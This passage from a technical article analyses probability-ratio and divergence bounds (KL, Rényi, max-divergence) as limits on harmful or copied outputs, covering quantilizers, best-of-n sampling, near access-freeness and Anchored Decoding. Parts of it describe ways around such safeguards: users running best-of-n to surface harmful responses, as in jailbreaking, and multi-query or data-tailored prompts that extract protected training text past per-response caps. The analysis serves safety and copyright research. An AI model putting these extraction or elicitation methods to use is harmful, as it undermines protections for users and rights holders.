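| KL divergence | 0.095 | 1 | 0.059 |
| Rényi, order 1.1 | 0.056 | 0.31 | 0.024 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rényi, order 10 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Max-divergence | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

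The Hölder bound is loose at low orders. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) points out that the divergence shrinks as α approaches 1, but the exponent also goes to zero, which raises the bound. In this example, the exact KL bound is tighter than the Hölder bound for all orders below about 1.22. The KL bound applies at these orders because a limit on D_α is also a limit on the KL divergence.

A limit of 1 nat is much stricter at the higher orders in the table. The worst-case distribution for KL, with a harm probability of 0.095, has an order-2 divergence of 9.1 nats and a max-divergence of 11.5 nats. The worst case for order 2 has a KL divergence of only 0.008 nats. A developer who replaces a KL budget of 1 nat with a max-divergence limit of 1 nat therefore also rules out many harmless changes, such as making one good answer ten times more likely.

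The Rényi divergence of Q from P is the same at every order when Q keeps only some of P's outputs and rescales their probabilities by a common factor, because every remaining output then has the same density ratio.

### Quantilizers

One selection rule of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent that maximizes a utility function may find solutions that score well but damage things the function leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. A quantilizer ranks the base distribution's actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction f in proportion to their base probabilities.

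Each action in the top fraction f becomes 1/f times as likely, and the rest get probability zero. If the probability of harm was p before, it is now at most p/f. With f = 1% and p = 10⁻⁶, that limit is 10⁻⁴. The KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and a KL budget of that size alone would allow a probability of harm as high as 0.38.

*When to use quantilization*, a forum post, restates a theorem that quantilizers give the best guarantee when the utility function leaves out a cost we know very little about. The cost is never negative, and its average under the base distribution is at most C. In the worst case, all of it falls on the action with the largest density ratio, so the expected cost under Q is C times that ratio. For a given cap on the ratio, we maximize expected utility by starting with the best action and giving each action as much probability as the cap allows until none is left,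 which is what a quantilizer does.

The assumption about C is plausible if the base distribution comes from a human teacher. The post argues that teachers may forget to penalize some possible failures, but they should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. The assumption fails if the harm is already too common in the base distribution. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction to the idea, describes the chance of an extreme action as minuscule, but this requires p to be far below f. If both are 1% and the harmful actions have the highest scores, the quantilizer always causes harm.

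### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling limits the ratio to n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability of each output when no two outputs have the same reward. It is aⁿ − bⁿ, where a is the base probability of drawing a reward no higher than this output's, and b is the base probability of drawing a strictly lower one. The difference a − b is P(y), and

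aⁿ − bⁿ = (a − b)(aⁿ⁻¹ + aⁿ⁻²b + … + bⁿ⁻¹).

The second bracket has n terms, none above 1, so the probability is at most n·P(y).

An even shorter argument bounds the probability of harm and also covers ties. The selected response can be harmful only if at least one of the n draws is harmful, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np. If harmful responses have the highest rewards, the selected response is harmful with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

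For n = 8 and p = 10⁻⁶, the probability of harm is therefore at most 8 × 10⁻⁶. The KL divergence is at most ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2 nats, and that bound alone would allow a probability of harm up to 0.11. Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergences of best-of-n. For n = 8, the divergence of order 2 is at most ln(64/15), or 1.45 nats, so Hölder's inequality limits the probability of harm to about 0.002. These bounds all apply to the same sampler, so the KL bound is far above the highest probability of harm that best-of-8 can actually reach.

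Many papers gave ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs with different rewards. Best-of-8 returns the worse one with probability 1/256, and the true divergence is 0.67 nats. The true divergence can't exceed ln 2 for any n, but the formula keeps growing with n. For long responses the formula is usually close, because each response is improbable. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.011 nats for n = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁴.

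The count n has to include every draw that affects the final choice. A user who collects 10,000 responses and keeps the most harmful is also doing best-of-n. If each response is harmful with probability p = 10⁻⁶, the user finds a harmful one about 1% of the time. If the provider already applies best-of-8 with a reward that favours the harm, n is 80,000 and the chance rises to 7.7%. Beirami and colleagues cite work that uses best-of-n for jailbreaking.

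### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, apply ratio caps to copying. For each protected work C, they compare the model with a safe model trained without access to C. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output distribution diverges from the safe model's by at most k bits. If the divergence is max-divergence, the model's probability of any output is at most 2ᵏ times the safe model's.

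Their Lemma 2.2 is the ratio bound in these terms. For any event, including the event that the output is substantially similar to C,

probability under the model ≤ 2ᵏ × probability under the safe model.

If the safe model would produce a passage with probability 10⁻¹³⁰, a max-divergence limit of 100 bits allows copying with probability up to about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, while a KL divergence limit of 100 bits (69 nats) allows up to 0.23. But at about 432 bits, both limits allow copying with certainty.

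The second factor is not tiny when the prompt contains the protected text and asks for a copy, because the safe model will copy it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable, much as a word processor would not infringe copyright if someone pasted a protected text into it.

One of their constructions splits the training data so that each protected work appears in only one half, then trains a model on each half. It gives every output the smaller of its two probabilities and rescales so that they sum to one. The smaller probabilities sum to the overlap of the two models, so rescaling divides them by the overlap. No output is therefore more than 1/overlap times as likely as it is under the model that never saw the work. With an overlap of 1%, this factor is 100, so k is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The cap depends on the prompt and gives little protection when the two models hardly agree.

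Lemma 2.3 covers KL divergence, with an extra assumption. Under the model's own output distribution, the log ratio must stay within a factor of 1 ± ε of its average, except with probability δ. If the KL divergence is at most k bits, then

probability under the model ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) × probability under the safe model + δ.

This follows from dividing the copied outputs into two groups. The density ratio is capped for those with a log ratio of at most (1 + ε)k, and all the others together have a probability of at most δ.

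The worst case for KL shows what this assumption excludes. With a KL budget of 1 nat and p = 10⁻⁶, the log ratio is about −0.1 for safe outputs and 11.5 for harmful ones. If we choose ε = 1.2, δ has to cover all the harmful outputs, so δ is 0.095 and the lemma gives the same bound as KL. The lemma improves on the KL bound only if very large ratios are much rarer than in this case.

A developer with access to both models' probabilities can test for this without being able to recognize harm. For any cutoff M in nats,

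q ≤ p·e^M + Q(log ratio above M).

If a million samples from Q all have a log ratio below 3, the last term is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. For p = 10⁻⁶, the probability of harm is then at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. But showing that this probability is below one in a million would take over three million samples even if p were negligible, and the result would apply only to the prompts in the test.

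### KL and max-divergence in Anchored Decoding

He et al. tested both divergences in Anchored Decoding, which keeps a risky model close to a safe one at every token. The max-divergence version multiplies the risky model's probabilities by a constant and clips any that exceed e^k times the safe model's, where k is the token's allowance in nats. It chooses the constant so that the results sum to one. With an allowance of 1 nat, clipping gives the memorized word in the earlier example a probability of 0.136 instead of 0.56.

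With He and colleagues' main pair of models, the max-divergence version had a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the KL version, but worse factual accuracy. They call it a strong alternative but mainly use KL, because they consider a worst-case limit too restrictive for copyright, where courts look for substantial similarity rather than a single very probable token. The experiment compares how useful the two rules are in practice, but a few hundred prompts are too few to test their guarantees for very rare events.

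### How copying remains possible

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2026; not the Cohen of the imitation theorems) shows that near access-freeness does not prevent verbatim copying. His two counterexamples do not contradict Lemma 2.2, but they violate assumptions needed to derive copyright protection from it.

In one of them, the model satisfies the same cap k on every prompt, however small k is, yet a user can recover the entire training set by asking many questions. The safe model only flips coins, so its answers contain no information about any work. For example, a model could answer prompt number i with a single bit that leans toward bit i of the training data. With k = 0.1, it can give the correct bit with probability 0.536 instead of 0.5. Asking about each bit 5,300 times and taking the majority answer recovers a text of 8,000 bits with over 99% probability, using about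 42 million queries.

The assumption that the user sends only one prompt fails here. The cap limits the ratio for each response, and these caps multiply over the conversation. After 42 million queries, the total allowance is 4.2 million bits, far more than the 8,000 needed to make the copy certain. Each response reveals almost nothing, so filtering or testing responses one at a time would not catch the copying.

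The other counterexample needs only one prompt, and it uses the construction that splits the data in half. Suppose that the training method stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect, and returns the work when a prompt matches that description. The model trained on the half with the work returns it with certainty. The other model gives it some tiny positive probability. Taking the smaller probability of each output leaves only the protected work, and rescaling makes its probability 1. Cohen suggests that a prompt describing rhymed advice about life's fears and choices could in this way produce the whole of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

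Here the cap k varies by prompt. If the second model gives the work a probability of 10⁻¹³⁰, k for this prompt is about 432 bits, which permits copying with probability 1. The prompt also depends on the training data, even though it contains none of the protected wording. Vyas and colleagues have another algorithm that enforces a fixed k, but Cohen notes that the same trick can keep it from terminating.

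These training methods are deliberately extreme, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. He also cites an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that reliably extracted infringing images from a protected image generator, although the algorithm they attacked differed somewhat from the original. Copies and quotations of a work may also remain in the safe model's data. The base rate of copying is then higher than expected, and no cap on the ratio corrects for that.

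Cohen's alternative places the cap on training. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one training item changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small failure term. Everything a user learns about the data from the model comes through training, so by the data-processing inequality the cap covers the whole interaction, however many prompts the user sends. The guarantee requires that no protected work's expression appears in more than one training item. If the failure term is zero, the probability of copying is at most

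(e^ε·N + 1)·β,

where N is the number of protected works on which the data draw, and β is a limit on the user's probability of copying a work with a model trained without it.

For ε = 5 and N = 200,000, a β of 10⁻⁹ limits the probability of copying to 3%, but at β = 10⁻⁶ the bound is above 1. Cohen says in his own example that 10⁻⁶ is enough to limit the risk to 10%, which does not match his formula. He conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of around 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, but nobody, including the user, can check it. He thinks that suitable datasets of tens of thousands of items are feasible, which might be enough for fine-tuning, but that building one large enough to pretrain a general-purpose model is hopeless.
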